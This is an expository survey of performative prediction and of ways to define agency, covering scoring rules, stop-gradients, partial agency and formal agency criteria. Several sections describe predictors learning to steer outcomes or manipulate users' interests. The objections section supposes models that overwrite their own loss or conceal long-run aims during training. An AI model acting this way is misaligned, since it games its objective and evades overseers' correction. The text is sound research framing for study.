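A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives a forecaster the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Squared error and log-loss are both strictly proper. This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work also relies on it.

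To see what happens without the assumption, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the true probability is p. For a two-outcome event and a smooth proper rule, the expected score of announcing p is

G(p) + G′(p) · (f(p) − p).

As p rises, this score changes at the rate

G″(p) · (f(p) − p) + G′(p) · f′(p).

The first term is the usual reward for accuracy, which pushes the forecast towards the true probability. The second is the reward for steering. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the forecaster can gain by moving away unless the second is zero too. The second term is zero only if small changes in the forecast don't affect the outcome's probability, or if G is flat at that point. For squared error, G is flat only at ½. At the ticket site's stable forecast of 0.6, G′ is 0.2 and f′ is 0.5, so the loss falls at a rate of 0.1 as the forecast rises.

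Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes and any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point when the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. The possible exception is a fixed point that gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also show that any such rule can fail even when the response is mild enough to have only one fixed point.

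How dishonest will the best forecast be? If it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms cancel, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

For squared error, the right-hand side is f′(p) · (p − ½). The gap is therefore at most half the slope of the response, and the same limit applies if the best forecast is 0 or 1. The ticket site's response has a slope of 0.5, so the limit is 0.25. Its best forecast is 1, which leads to a true probability of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2.

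The researchers also simulated forecasts of five outcomes with randomly generated linear responses. In 948 completed runs, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The researchers consider this error substantial, but random linear responses may not resemble how people react to forecasts.

### Changing the scoring rule

According to the formula for the gap, a rule for which G′/G″ is small everywhere would keep the best forecast close to honest. For example, if G(p) = eᵏᵖ, this ratio is 1/k at every p, so with k = 50 and a slope of at most 0.5, the gap is at most 0.01.

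But this rule penalizes errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. The penalty for a small error near 2/3 is about e^(50/6), or 4,000, times the penalty for the same error near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and that a model trained this way might predict poorly near 1/2. They prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this defect.

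The rule also leaves the choice among fixed points open. Since eᵏᵖ rises with p, the newspaper would now favour a forecast near 0.9 and cause the run. With e⁻ᵏᵖ instead, it would favour 0.05, but the designer would have to know in advance which outcome is better.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. The forecaster can shift the forecast in a way that has little direct effect on the score, while the response to this shift moves the true probabilities in a direction that raises the score. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studies a narrower model, with two outcomes and a forecaster who is audited, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation there.

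### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to remove the forecast's influence rather than change the rule. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI "oracles" (systems that only make predictions) did this, for example by asking the oracle about a counterfactual world it cannot affect.

Suppose the ticket site hides a random tenth of its forecasts and is scored only on those. The hidden forecasts cannot affect ticket sales, and the published ones are not scored, so the site gains nothing by exaggerating. Its best forecast is 0.3, the probability of a sellout when nobody sees a forecast.

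The drawback is that 0.3 is wrong for the concerts whose forecasts people see, because publishing it raises the true probability to 0.45. Readers learn how likely the outcome would have been without the forecast, which may be enough to decide whether to act on a warning, but not to know how full the hall will be. The site also has only a tenth as much data for scoring. And if the forecasts guide an important decision, hiding one means making that decision without it.

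### Making forecasters compete

A forecaster can also predict what would follow from each available action and let a decision-maker choose. If the forecast affects the outcome only through this choice, each prediction already accounts for that effect. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this arrangement creates a new incentive, because the forecaster can influence which action the decision-maker takes.

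The problem comes from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a firm can launch product A, which has a 50% chance of success, or product B, which has a 25% chance. It pays a forecaster by the log score, which is log-loss with its sign reversed. If the forecaster is honest, the firm launches A and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the firm launches B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the firm always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive to lie for a single forecaster.

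Hudson uses at least two forecasters and subtracts from each one's score the average score of the others. Launching a more predictable product then raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains from it. Suppose the firm goes by the most favourable forecast for each product. If one forecaster says 20% for A and the other honestly says 50%, the firm still launches A. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is −0.92 and the honest one's is −0.69, so the dishonest forecaster has a net loss of about 0.22. Claiming that B has a 90% chance would make the firm launch B, but the dishonest forecaster's net loss would be about 1.19.

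With this arrangement, the firm chooses the best product in every equilibrium, and all forecasts for that product are accurate. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Honest conditional forecasts are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

The result has several limits:

- Forecasts for products the firm does not launch may be inaccurate, because nobody scores them. Choosing partly at random can fix this for any product the firm is willing to risk launching.
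- The list of actions must be detailed enough. A professor who asks only which restaurant to visit may still choose a cheaper dish after reading that lunch there will be disappointing.
- The main theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters have different information.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for their influence on the decision-maker. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Accuracy and results both improved with competition. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model also removed steering that a model had already learned, faster than training without the reward for influence. This suggests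 that the method can still work when predictions differ slightly, though the simulation was far simpler than any real decision.

### What training passes back

Whether a predictor learns to steer depends partly on how its training uses the score. Suppose the ticket site adjusts its forecast q slightly after each concert to reduce the squared error (y − q)². The usual method, gradient descent, treats the result y as given and follows the slope 2(q − y). Since y averages 0.3 + 0.5q, the average slope is

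2(q − 0.3 − 0.5q) = q − 0.6.

The forecast therefore moves towards 0.6. If the calculation included the forecast's effect on the result, the expected loss would be 0.3 − 0.1q, with a slope of −0.1 everywhere, and the forecast would rise to 1. Programmers call the device that leaves out such an effect a stop-gradient, because it prevents the calculation of slopes from passing through part of a formula. Ordinary gradient descent on observed results also leaves out the forecast's effect, even if nobody adds a stop-gradient.

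Oesterheld and colleagues describe several ways in which a predictor can come to account for its forecast's effect on the outcome. If the site treated its forecast as an action and compared the average results of different choices, it would find a loss of 0.245 for a forecast of 0.55 and 0.235 for 0.65, and would keep raising the forecast. A reinforcement learner that estimates the value of each possible forecast would do the same. An engineer who tries many learning algorithms and keeps the one with the lowest total loss when deployed might also end up with higher forecasts, even if every algorithm in the trial ignores its own influence.

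A language model can't steer the next word while training on recorded text, because the word is already fixed when the model predicts it. But Hudson notes that a model trained only on historical data might still steer outcomes after deployment, if it generalises from "predict well" to "obtain a good score" and recognises that it can now affect the result. A model that searches through possible predictions and compares their expected scores might also steer the outcome.

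### Partial agency

Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) treats stop-gradients as one example of a wider pattern, in which an agent optimises through some of its channels of influence and ignores others. The essay compares three ways to describe this pattern.

The stop-gradient can be compared to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the others'. The players ignore the possibility that others know their strategy and adjust to it, so they optimise their direct effect on the result but not their effect on other players' choices.

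Another description is myopia, meaning that a learner gets credit only for results in the current step or episode. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A reputation for going straight would make future opponents swerve more often, but a myopic learner does not try to build one because the benefit comes in later rounds.

Demski uses the term "directionality" to mean that when a learner's beliefs disagree with the world, it should change its beliefs rather than the world. Either change would reduce prediction error, so it is unclear why a system trained to reduce that error would make only one of them.

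His proposed answer depends on how training assigns credit within the network. Suppose a neural network could answer one question slightly badly in a way that made the next question much easier. Training would penalise the parts that produced the bad answer. It would reward whichever parts answered the easier question correctly, whether or not they had helped to make it easier. The parts that manipulate the data would therefore take the whole penalty but share the reward with other parts.

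Demski makes the same argument for learners that weight many hypotheses by how well they have predicted. Suppose one hypothesis manipulates the data, which adds 0.25 to its log-loss each day, while a second makes only honest predictions. Both predict the resulting easy data equally well. Each day, the odds in favour of the manipulative hypothesis shrink to e⁻⁰·²⁵, or about 78%, of their previous value. After ten days they are about 8% of their initial value. Eventually the manipulative hypothesis has too little weight to affect the forecast, and the manipulation stops.

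Reinforcement learning differs because it explicitly tracks how actions affect later rewards, but Demski thinks all learning tends to be episodic. A learner has to repeat a task and receive feedback, and each attempt is credited only with its own results. Discounting has a similar effect, since rewards far enough in the future hardly matter. Environments where the learner can always return to an earlier state also separate attempts, though less sharply. Demski tentatively concludes that learning produces partial agency by default and that full agency may be an idealisation, but he does not claim that every learning algorithm must produce partial agents.

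### Objections to partial agency by default

Wei Dai replied that myopia does not guarantee that a system will only fit its beliefs to the world. Training might produce a model that contains an optimiser with its own goal, such as minimising the number stored as its loss. This model would give good answers during training, but if it became capable enough, it might instead output text that exploits a flaw in the computer to overwrite the loss or the correct answer. Training the model one question at a time would not prevent this, because the exploit does not require sacrificing accuracy now for accuracy later. Demski agreed that myopia may be the weaker condition.

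Another commenter doubted that training would produce such a goal, because a model would need to understand its own computer in detail to represent it, and simpler goals would usually come first. Dai answered that simpler goals would match the loss less exactly, so extended training on varied data could eventually favour the more complicated one. A third commenter described how a model that aims at accurate answers could learn that these always match the values stored in memory, and start aiming at the stored values instead. These arguments concern hypothetical systems, and nobody offered an experiment to decide between them.

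A commenter separately objected that a system could care about the long run but behave myopically during training, either because it discounts the future or because it conceals its aims. It would then avoid the penalties that would remove an open manipulator. The commenter added that full agents may be simpler to specify than partial ones, which could make a learning process more likely to find them. Demski replied that if training discourages manipulation, manipulators should lose in the long run, even if they are common at first. This addresses simplicity but not concealment, because a system that waits until after training to manipulate avoids being penalized.

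Another commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which copy the most successful models and discard the rest, would favour non-myopic behaviour if they ran for long enough, but later withdrew the argument. Whether such selection can reward steering depends on who receives the benefit. In the example with two hypotheses, the honest one benefits from the steering as much as the manipulative one. If each learner had its own environment, a manipulator would keep the benefit.

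### The 2020 experiments

Krueger and colleagues tested this situation by comparing ordinary learners with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each normally in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Population-based training is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process selects or adjusts the learners.

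In one test, the learner receives no input and must predict two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both have an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, y₁ is exactly zero at the next step. Steering this way adds about 0.5², or 0.25, to the squared error per step and removes the entire variance of y₁. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, steering at every step reduces the total squared error per step from 2 to about 1.25.

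The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next one by 1. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −½. The researchers set the learner's discount factor to zero, so it should defect, because only the current reward counts. A learner fails this test if it mostly cooperates.

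Learners trained by gradient methods without an outer process almost never failed either test. With population-based training, they often failed when the population was large, and they failed more often when the intervals between rounds of copying were shorter. Both setups used the same score and differed only in the learning procedure.

The researchers suggest two reasons. The first is that selection after several steps rewards learners for the delayed benefits of their earlier actions. But this cannot explain the failures that also occurred when selection followed every step. The second is that a learner's current policy is related to its previous action. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it is likely to be in the better state. If every learner is cooperating and one starts to defect, it earns ½ and the algorithm copies it. At the next step, its earlier defection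 lowers its payoff to −½, less than the cooperators earn, so it is likely to be replaced.

Two control experiments support these explanations. In the first, the researchers replaced population-based selection with an outer learner that maximised total reward over an interval, and non-myopic behaviour appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. In the second, they tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, without any outer process. It failed in 10 of 30 runs, and in the failures shown in detail it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The failures required starting the learner in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of having been punished for defecting. Without this set-up, it always learned to defect.

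The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment. With swapping, a learner that cooperates improves the next step for whichever learner takes its place, so it no longer gains an advantage over the others. Swapping reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, and none of the Q-learners failed. The exception was population-based training with only 10 learners and copying after every step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

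The next simulation models a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the system chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Showing an article to one type of user increases that type's interest in its topic. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The system can therefore make clicks easier to predict by changing people's interests or by changing who uses the service.

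Over 20 trials, systems with population-based training became accurate sooner than those with ordinary training. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Faster learning alone might explain some of this, so the researchers also compared systems at the same level of accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, and above 60% it caused more. This suggests that only fairly capable systems benefited from changing their audience. But the researchers built the effects on users into the simulation, which they call an extremely crude representation of reality. The results show that the choice of training method can increase steering, but they don't measure how much steering occurs on real news services.

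Context swapping made no clear difference to how fast or how much the audience changed under population-based training, and it slowed learning in ordinary systems. The researchers think this is because the copies of the environment diverge as their users change, so a system that has adapted to one audience may perform poorly when it moves to another.

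## Definitions and measures of agency

Krueger and colleagues could detect steering because they had built the environments and knew what a learner would gain by changing them. We need a general criterion of agency for other systems, and researchers have proposed several. We can compare these criteria on four cases: the tide table, the traffic forecast for the bridge, the thermostat, and a random-number generator that turns a motor left or right every second without receiving any input.

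### Influence and empowerment

One criterion is whether a system's outputs influence what it observes. Directed information, the measure that Massey defined for pairs of series, seems suited to this. We can write it as the difference between two uncertainties, added up over time:

I(aⁿ → oⁿ) = Σₜ [H(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁) − H(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ)],

where H is entropy in bits.

Suppose a sensor reports the direction of the motor's last turn but is wrong 10% of the time. If the generator chooses left and right equally often, the next reading is a coin flip to anyone who doesn't know the output, with an uncertainty of 1 bit. Someone who knows the output is uncertain only about the sensor's error, which leaves 0.47 bits. The directed information is the difference, 0.53 bits per step. No policy can exceed this, because the first uncertainty is at most 1 bit and the second is always 0.47 bits.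 The directed information would fall to 0.21 bits per step if the generator chose left 90% of the time, and to zero if it always chose left. It is also zero for a passive predictor that uses only past observations.

Directed information can be positive without influence. Suppose it rains on half of all days, at random, and a forecaster with satellite images correctly predicts rain or no rain 90% of the time. If the record omits the images, the directed information from forecasts to weather is 0.53 bits per day. Directed information can also be zero despite influence. Suppose a thermostat's setting depends only on the last temperature reading. The setting adds no information to a record that already includes the reading, so the directed information from the thermostat to the room is zero, even though the heater warms the room.

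Empowerment avoids both errors because it measures what a system's outputs could do under any policy. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Capdepuy extended it to systems with feedback in 2011. In Capdepuy's version,

empowerment = max over π of I(aⁿ → oⁿ),

where each policy π can use only the recorded history and its own randomness. The 2005 version considers only sequences of actions chosen in advance and their effect on the final observation. For ten steps of the motor, it gives 0.53 bits, because only the last output affects the last reading. Capdepuy's version gives 5.3 bits.

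*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives a form of the 2005 definition of empowerment that can depend on the current state. In a cold room, turning the heater on raises the chance of warmth an hour later from 0.1 to 0.8, which gives an empowerment of 0.40 bits. In a warm room, it raises the chance only from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives 0.15 bits. The tide table's empowerment is zero because its predictions do not affect the tides.

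Influence, however, is too weak a criterion of agency, because the traffic forecast, the thermostat and the random motor all have it. The random motor even has the highest possible directed information for its sensor, although its movements serve no purpose.

### Plasticity

The random motor differs from the thermostat because its observations do not affect its actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call the missing capacity plasticity and define it as the directed information from observations to actions, maximised over a chosen set of environments. They also generalise directed information so that the observations and actions can come from different periods.

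In the heated room, the thermostat's plasticity is 0.89 bits per hour. This is the average uncertainty about the next reading, and therefore about the next heater setting, for someone who knows the past settings. The random motor has no plasticity. Neither does a heater on a 24-hour timer, because its settings depend only on the time.

Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. They present this as speculation and leave a full analysis for later work. The criterion excludes the tide table and the random motor. It includes the thermostat if we calculate empowerment over all the policies that could run the heater, since the thermostat's own policy gives zero. But it also includes the traffic forecast, which responds to past traffic and affects future traffic. The criterion does not depend on why a policy is in place,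 so it can't distinguish a policy that someone selected for its influence from one whose influence is incidental.

The paper's main result, that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment and vice versa, raises another difficulty. Formally, an agent turns a history into an action and an environment turns a history into an observation, so the two can swap roles. Abel and colleagues give the example of two poker players, each of whom is the other's environment. The same symmetry holds between a thermostat and a room. If the thermostat is an agent because it both influences the room and responds to it, the room must be an agent too.

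The two capacities also limit each other, because their sum over the same period cannot exceed the information that the actions or the observations can carry, whichever is less. For the heater and the temperature sensor, each with two possible values, the limit is about 1 bit per hour. Abel and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and a coin flip decides whether the light is on. The lever's control over the light increases with each room and is complete in the last. The mouse can therefore learn the most from the light in the first room and influence it the most in the last.

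A low score can also be misleading. Abel and colleagues point out that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, because nothing could have happened differently. The thermostat that alternates between "on" at 19 degrees and "off" at 20 in a perfectly predictable room would therefore have no plasticity, although it responds to every reading. Empowerment can be low because of outside constraints. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that a brain does not lose its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out its intended actions. It concludes that agency cannot be judged from behaviour alone, and proposes a condition on how a system processes information. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it could be used to rule out agency but not to prove it.

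### Explaining behaviour by goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed looking at how we explain a system's behaviour. We take the *physical stance* when we predict behaviour from physical laws and the system's composition, and the *design stance* when we predict it from what the system is designed to do. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent and predict its choices from its beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is useful for predicting a chess player's moves, but not a thrown stone's path, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

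Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, whereas an *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

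The test used an object that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each device description is a rule that sets the next move based on the previous move and the contents of the next cell. There are 4²⁴ such rules, or about 10¹⁴, and the calculation also allows for errors. The agent descriptions have only four possible goals, one for each balloon, with an unknown error rate.

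Suppose the object makes ten moves in a row towards one balloon, and each is the only best move. If all error rates are equally likely, an agent trying to reach that balloon would do this with probability 1/11. Each goal has a prior probability of 1/4, so the agent description gives the path a probability of at least 1/44. If the object chose among four directions at random, the path would have a probability of less than one in a million.

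Orseau and colleagues report how surprising each path was under the two descriptions, measured by the negative natural logarithm of its probability. Lower numbers indicate a better explanation:

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
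| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The random path is the closest of these cases to our random motor. With equal priors, the object has a 92% chance of being a device, but neither description fits its path well. Giving each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step would have scored 138.6, which is better than either description.

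This approach needs only a record of inputs and outputs and a list of possible goals and devices, but it can count a passive predictor as an agent. Orseau and colleagues note that the neural network that proposes moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of weights. By the same reasoning, the simplest description of a neural network that forecasts tides might be that it aims for accuracy, although its forecasts do not affect the tides.

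### How the priors affect the verdict

The result depends on the observer's prior beliefs. The straight path to the balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. After seeing this path, an observer who began with equal odds would be almost certain that the object was an agent, while one who began by thinking that only one object in 10,000 was an agent would put the chance at 9%.

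The agent score also depends on which goals the model allows. The object that headed for two balloons in turn scores 30.3 under a model that lets the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the agent must keep one goal throughout, the score is 92.1, and the object looks like a device.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends almost entirely on the priors. Dennett considered it the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance could be reasonable. Orseau and colleagues explain that we can describe it equally briefly as a device that heats when the temperature is too low or as an agent that keeps the temperature near a target. If both descriptions predict every switch correctly, and each has a prior probability of 2⁻ˡ, where l is its length in bits, then a 30-bit device description and a 33-bit agent description make the thermostat eight times as likely to be a device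 as an agent. In another language the lengths might be reversed. More observations would not settle the question, because both descriptions predict them equally well.

Considering every possible computer program as a device might remove this dependence, but it would limit the evidence for agency. One of these programs would read a goal and calculate the best actions, as an agent does. Describing an agent as a device would then take only a fixed number of extra bits, so even an unlimited record could provide only limited evidence for agency. If the prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run, almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the time spent planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating for this by giving goals a lower prior, for example by counting the length of each goal's description twice.

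### Adapting to changed consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a method based only on actual behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, may mistake a rock that blocks a pipe for an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size stops the flow as well as a valve designed to do so. They add that the method can reveal little about a system that makes only one yes-or-no choice, because no description of its behaviour is shorter than the behaviour itself.

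"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock in a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets prices to make a profit would charge different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, it moves as intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

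0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese will start going left. It should also start going left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice makes it slip 75% of the time.

A further experiment can show whether the mouse values its position or only the cheese. If the chance of getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, a mouse that values only the cheese has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments can identify a system's decisions and goals if the agents always respond optimally and several other conditions hold.

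Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have chosen a different rule if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its creation process together count as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count a reinforcement-learning training process as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces.

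Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent also covers some predictors. In one example, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward each action will bring. They classify the critic as a separate agent whose goal is to match its predictions to the actual rewards. A tide forecaster who revises a model to improve its score might also count as an agent, if we include the score among the variables.

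Adapting to a change in influence therefore does not prove that a predictor is steering. For example, if the share of concertgoers who see the ticket site's forecasts fell to 40%, ordinary retraining would move the site's forecast from 0.6 to 0.375, while a site that chose forecasts for their effect on its loss would move from 1 to 0.333. Both sites adapt, but only the second exploits its influence, so we need to know where each forecast ends up, as well as whether it moves, to tell them apart.

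Kenton and colleagues show that a proposed safeguard against steering can fail. The safeguard was to train a recommender system on clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than on actual clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers usually build such a model from past user data. If users had responded differently to recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the policy trained on it. The recommender would therefore still adapt to how its recommendations influence people. The diagram researchers had used to argue the system was safe left out this dependence.

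### Why one record is not enough

To apply the causal definition, we need to know how the policy would change if the response law were different. A record from one fixed loop covers only one policy and one response law. Suppose one house has an ordinary thermostat and another has a controller that would reverse its rule if the heater began to cool the room. As long as both heaters work, the two houses can produce the same records.

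Random changes to the heater setting would reveal the response law, as they did for the regulated machine, but not how either controller would adapt to a new response law. To learn that, an experimenter would have to change what the heater does and wait for the controller to adapt. A short experiment could miss the adaptation, because a learning system may need many trials and a manufacturer may take years to redesign a thermostat.

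Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, connects the learning process to its eventual result. In one example, a learner repeatedly chooses among several slot machines and updates its policy after each reward. A step-by-step description contains only actions, rewards and updates. Once learning has converged, a simpler description can leave out the steps and state how the policy depends on the machines' rewards. This simpler description looks like one of an agent pursuing a goal. Ånestrand compares the two descriptions to Dennett's physical and intentional stances, and notes that not every simplified description of this kind represents an agent.

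### Policies that do not stay fixed

In the usual model of an agent, the environment changes and the policy is fixed. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward function from behaviour, normally one that explains the whole record. If the reward function could change freely at every step, every record would fit some sequence of reward functions. Orseau and colleagues compromise by allowing the goal to change but assigning changes a low probability.

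A fixed policy is a reasonable assumption for a robot vacuum cleaner that runs the same program every day, but less so for people. Someone who puts off filing a tax return may be less willing to do it next week than they expect, because delaying can become a habit. In that case, the action changes the policy that will choose later actions.

We can easily answer part of this criticism by treating a learner's whole procedure as one fixed rule from histories to actions, as with online learning algorithms. The person's habit of delaying could then be part of the rule. But this does not cover changes from outside the recorded history, such as damage to a processor or an engineer rewriting the program. We could allow any part of the policy to change, but many standard results in planning and reinforcement learning would no longer apply.

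### The enactive definition

The enactive approach in cognitive science, which takes living organisms as its starting point, requires an agent's goals to be its own. A thermostat does not meet this requirement, because its manufacturer and owner decide what temperature it should maintain. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed an influential definition of this kind in 2009. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) lists its three conditions: individuality (the agent is distinct from its surroundings), interactional asymmetry (it is the source of its own actions) and normativity (it regulates its interactions by norms that it determines itself).

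The random motor arguably meets the second condition, because the cause of each movement is inside the system. However, it has no norm that makes a left turn better or worse than a right turn. The thermostat has a norm, but did not set it. To apply this definition, we need to know how a system's goals arise from its own organisation, and its inputs and outputs may not reveal this.

The criteria give different verdicts on the four cases:

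| Criterion | What we need to observe | Tide table | Traffic forecast | Thermostat | Random motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Effects of outputs under different policies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empowerment and plasticity | Also how observations affect outputs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best explained by a goal | Inputs and outputs, with priors over goals and devices | Possibly | Possibly | Borderline | Probably not |
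| Adapts to changed consequences, by itself | Behaviour after a lasting change in what actions do | No | No | No | No |
| Adapts, with its designers or training | The same, with time for redesign or retraining | If its score counts as a consequence | If its score counts as a consequence | Yes | Depends on why someone built it |
| Enactive definition | How the system produces its own goals | No | No | No | No |

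### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Much of this disagreement comes from choices that an observer makes before testing anything. In a second paper, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement of agency depends on such choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four properties, based largely on the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a frame:

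- **Individuality.** An observer must decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings. With a learning program, we could include the random-number generator or leave it out, and some of the program's measurable properties would change as a result.
- **Source of action.** Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own method depends on which variables the model includes. If a model leaves out a system's real goal, for example, the method will treat the causes of that goal as the goal.
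- **Goals.** We can interpret any behaviour as directed to some goal, such as a rock's "goal" of rolling downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
- **Adaptivity.** A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but always follows the same rule. Whether it adapts depends on which of these counts.

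Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not define reference frames mathematically or prove that agency depends on them, although they think both are possible.

The argument's main weakness is that it infers that choices are arbitrary from the fact that an observer has to make them. The thermostat by itself does not adapt when heating becomes cooling, but the thermostat together with its designers does. These answers do not contradict each other because they are about different systems. Observers who agree on the system, the change and the time allowed for adaptation can expect to get the same answer.

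Some of the relevant distinctions may also belong to the system itself. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) separates a system's own organisation from an observer's interpretation of it. It points out that a cell's signalling network responds to some differences between molecules and ignores others, whatever categories a biologist uses. The bacterium *E. coli* reduces the activity of its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. If rising temperature stops being followed by falling oxygen, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response. The link between temperature and oxygen is therefore part of how the bacteria regulate themselves, whether or not an observer notices it.

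Horibe and Suzuki's paper answers only part of the argument by Abel and colleagues, and was not written as a reply to it. The paper gives observers a reason to prefer certain boundaries and variables, which is that they may match distinctions the system itself makes. Goals are harder to settle this way. Two different goals may each explain everything a system does, and even everything it would do under any available experiment. Choosing the simpler goal requires a standard of simplicity, and the thermostat example shows that a different standard can reverse the choice.

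## Whether keeping a steady state amounts to agency

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle comes closest to deriving agency from stationarity. It applies to a system that has a boundary and stays much the same while its surroundings disturb it, such as a living cell. According to the principle, the inside of such a system will look as if it infers what is outside and acts to keep the system in its usual condition. If this is right, a steady state and a boundary are enough for something that resembles agency.

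### From a steady state to a belief

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, derive this conclusion for systems with a Gaussian steady state. They divide the world into an outside state x, a boundary state b and an inside state m. For a cell, b might describe the membrane. The combined system is at a steady state if x, b and m have the same joint distribution at every moment. The boundary is a Markov blanket if the inside and outside are independent once b is known:

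P(x, m | b) = P(x | b) · P(m | b).

Someone who knows b then learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside.

In their simplest example, each part is a single number with mean 0. The variance is 1 for the boundary b and 0.75 for x and m. The boundary has a correlation of −1/√3 (about −0.58) with each of the other two parts, and the inside and outside have a correlation of 1/3 with each other. Their shared link to b would alone produce a correlation of (−1/√3)² = 1/3, so b is a Markov blanket.

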